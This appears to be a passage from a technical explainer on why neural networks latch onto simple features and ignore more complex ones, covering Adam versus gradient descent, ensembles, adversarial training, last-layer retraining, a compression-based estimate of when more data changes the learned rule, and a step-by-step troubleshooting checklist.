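In practice ε is positive, so Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, once the gradients are much smaller than ε. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes for linear classifiers. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (ln(1/ε))², which is about 340 for ε = 10⁻⁸. But the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin at that point, and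 reaching a much better Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. Most training runs would stop long before then. A large ε makes this change happen sooner and could remove Adam's advantage.

Those results assume full batches. Li, Tang and Zou (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* that momentum lets small batches come close to the full-batch margin for linear classifiers trained with sign descent or Muon. Without momentum, small-batch training can fail to classify the data correctly.

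### Using features the network has ignored

Shah and colleagues found that averaging several networks helped on data where all the features were five-band slabs, because each network had picked different coordinates at random. Single networks reached about 75% test accuracy, and ensembles of five and ten improved on this by roughly 15% and 20%. Averaging did not help with the blurred linear coordinate, because the networks all made the same mistakes.

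Adversarial training did not solve the problem either. This method trains a network on inputs altered slightly to raise its loss, which should reward a wider margin. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten five-band coordinates and ten seven-band ones, which had wider gaps between the classes. A classifier using all twenty could have a margin of 0.62, compared with 0.30 using only the simpler ten. The trained networks became somewhat more robust by combining several five-band coordinates, but they still used none of the seven-band ones.

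A more promising approach is to make each new network rely on different input directions. Morwani and colleagues trained networks one after another, each without the directions that the earlier ones relied on, and then combined them. The combined predictions were significantly more robust to random noise in the inputs. Each network can still have a flat boundary, so the combined boundary needs testing too.

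Retraining the last layer takes less compute if the earlier layers already contain the missing feature, as they did for the stacked images. It requires a set of examples in which the simple feature does not predict the label.

Retraining only the output weights can't fix a two-layer network whose hidden neurons have all aligned with v or −v. Every hidden neuron responds only to v · x, so new output weights cannot bring in any other feature. The first layer needs retraining too.

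Starting from a network that has already learned the complex feature helps somewhat, but only if enough of its weights are kept. Shah and colleagues also tried mixing the weights of a slab-trained network with random ones. If at most half of the mixture came from the slab-trained network, further training with the linear coordinate present completely erased what had been learned about the slabs.

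### When more data changes the rule

Marty and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much data it takes for a network to switch from a simple feature to a complex one. They treat training as compression. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, C, plus the extra bits needed to correct its predictions, D per example. With N examples, the total is C + ND. The complex rule becomes cheaper when

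N > (C_complex − C_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

Suppose the simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per example, and the complex rule takes 2,000 bits and 0.05 extra bits per example. The switch to the complex rule should come at 7,600 examples.

To estimate C, the researchers trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the loss above its final level. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They tested the account on coloured handwritten digits with small watermarks, varying how reliable and how complicated the features were. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks changed features gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

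The formula also suggests why more data may not help. If the simple rule is already perfect, D_simple is zero and the network never switches away from that rule. This matches the slab experiments in which the linear coordinate was perfectly reliable.

The blurred coordinate gives no information about 10% of the examples, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.1 extra bits per example, or 4,000 bits for the 40,000 training examples. The networks did not switch to the slab rule, which suggests that the rule takes more than 4,000 extra bits to describe. But they could learn the slabs from 40,000 examples when the blurred coordinate was absent, so the rule should take at most about 40,000 bits. This roughly puts the switch between 40,000 and 400,000 examples. Repeating the experiment with ten times as much data would be a good test of the theory.

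More data can also lead a network to a worse rule. In the watermark experiments, networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which were more predictive in training but would fail on images from a new source.

### When the flat boundary is worth keeping

A linear boundary is often almost as accurate as a nonlinear one on data like the training data. On the Gaussian clusters, where the best boundary is clearly nonlinear, Adam gained less than one point of accuracy. Vasudeva and colleagues do not argue that Adam is always better, and they cite an image-like task on which convolutional networks generalised better with gradient descent.

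The bias towards nearly linear boundaries also protects against noisy labels, because a network that can easily bend its boundary can bend it around mislabelled points. In Boursier and Flammarion's regression experiments, the networks that fitted every noisy target did much worse on new data than those that stayed almost linear.

A network that relies on one feature fails when input noise corrupts that feature, while a network that combines several features can average out some of the noise. This is consistent with Morwani and colleagues' finding that their combined networks were more robust.

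### What to try, in order

1. Check that a better rule is available. Remove or shuffle the simple feature in the training data and retrain the same architecture. If the new network does no better than guessing, the optimiser is probably not the problem.
2. Check that training has gone far enough. Continue while held-out accuracy is rising, and count dead neurons.
3. Switch to Adam, with ε at 10⁻⁸ and large batches. Tune the learning rate separately for each optimiser and compare networks at the same training loss. If preprocessing mixes the input features together, try the original inputs too.
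4. If SGD is necessary, raise the learning rate towards the point where training fails. If the weights hardly move during training, reduce the initialisation scale.
5. Add examples in which the simple feature gives the wrong answer. These raise the cost of relying on it, so they should help more than the same number of ordinary examples.
6. Retrain the last layer on balanced data. If accuracy rises sharply, the missing feature was already in the network. If it does not, retrain the earlier layers as well, starting from a network trained without the simple feature.
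7. Train a second network with the first one's main directions removed, and combine their predictions.
8. After each change, test the boundary and measure accuracy on fresh data, including the conditions in which the simple feature might fail. If the boundary bends but accuracy does not improve, go back to the flat one.
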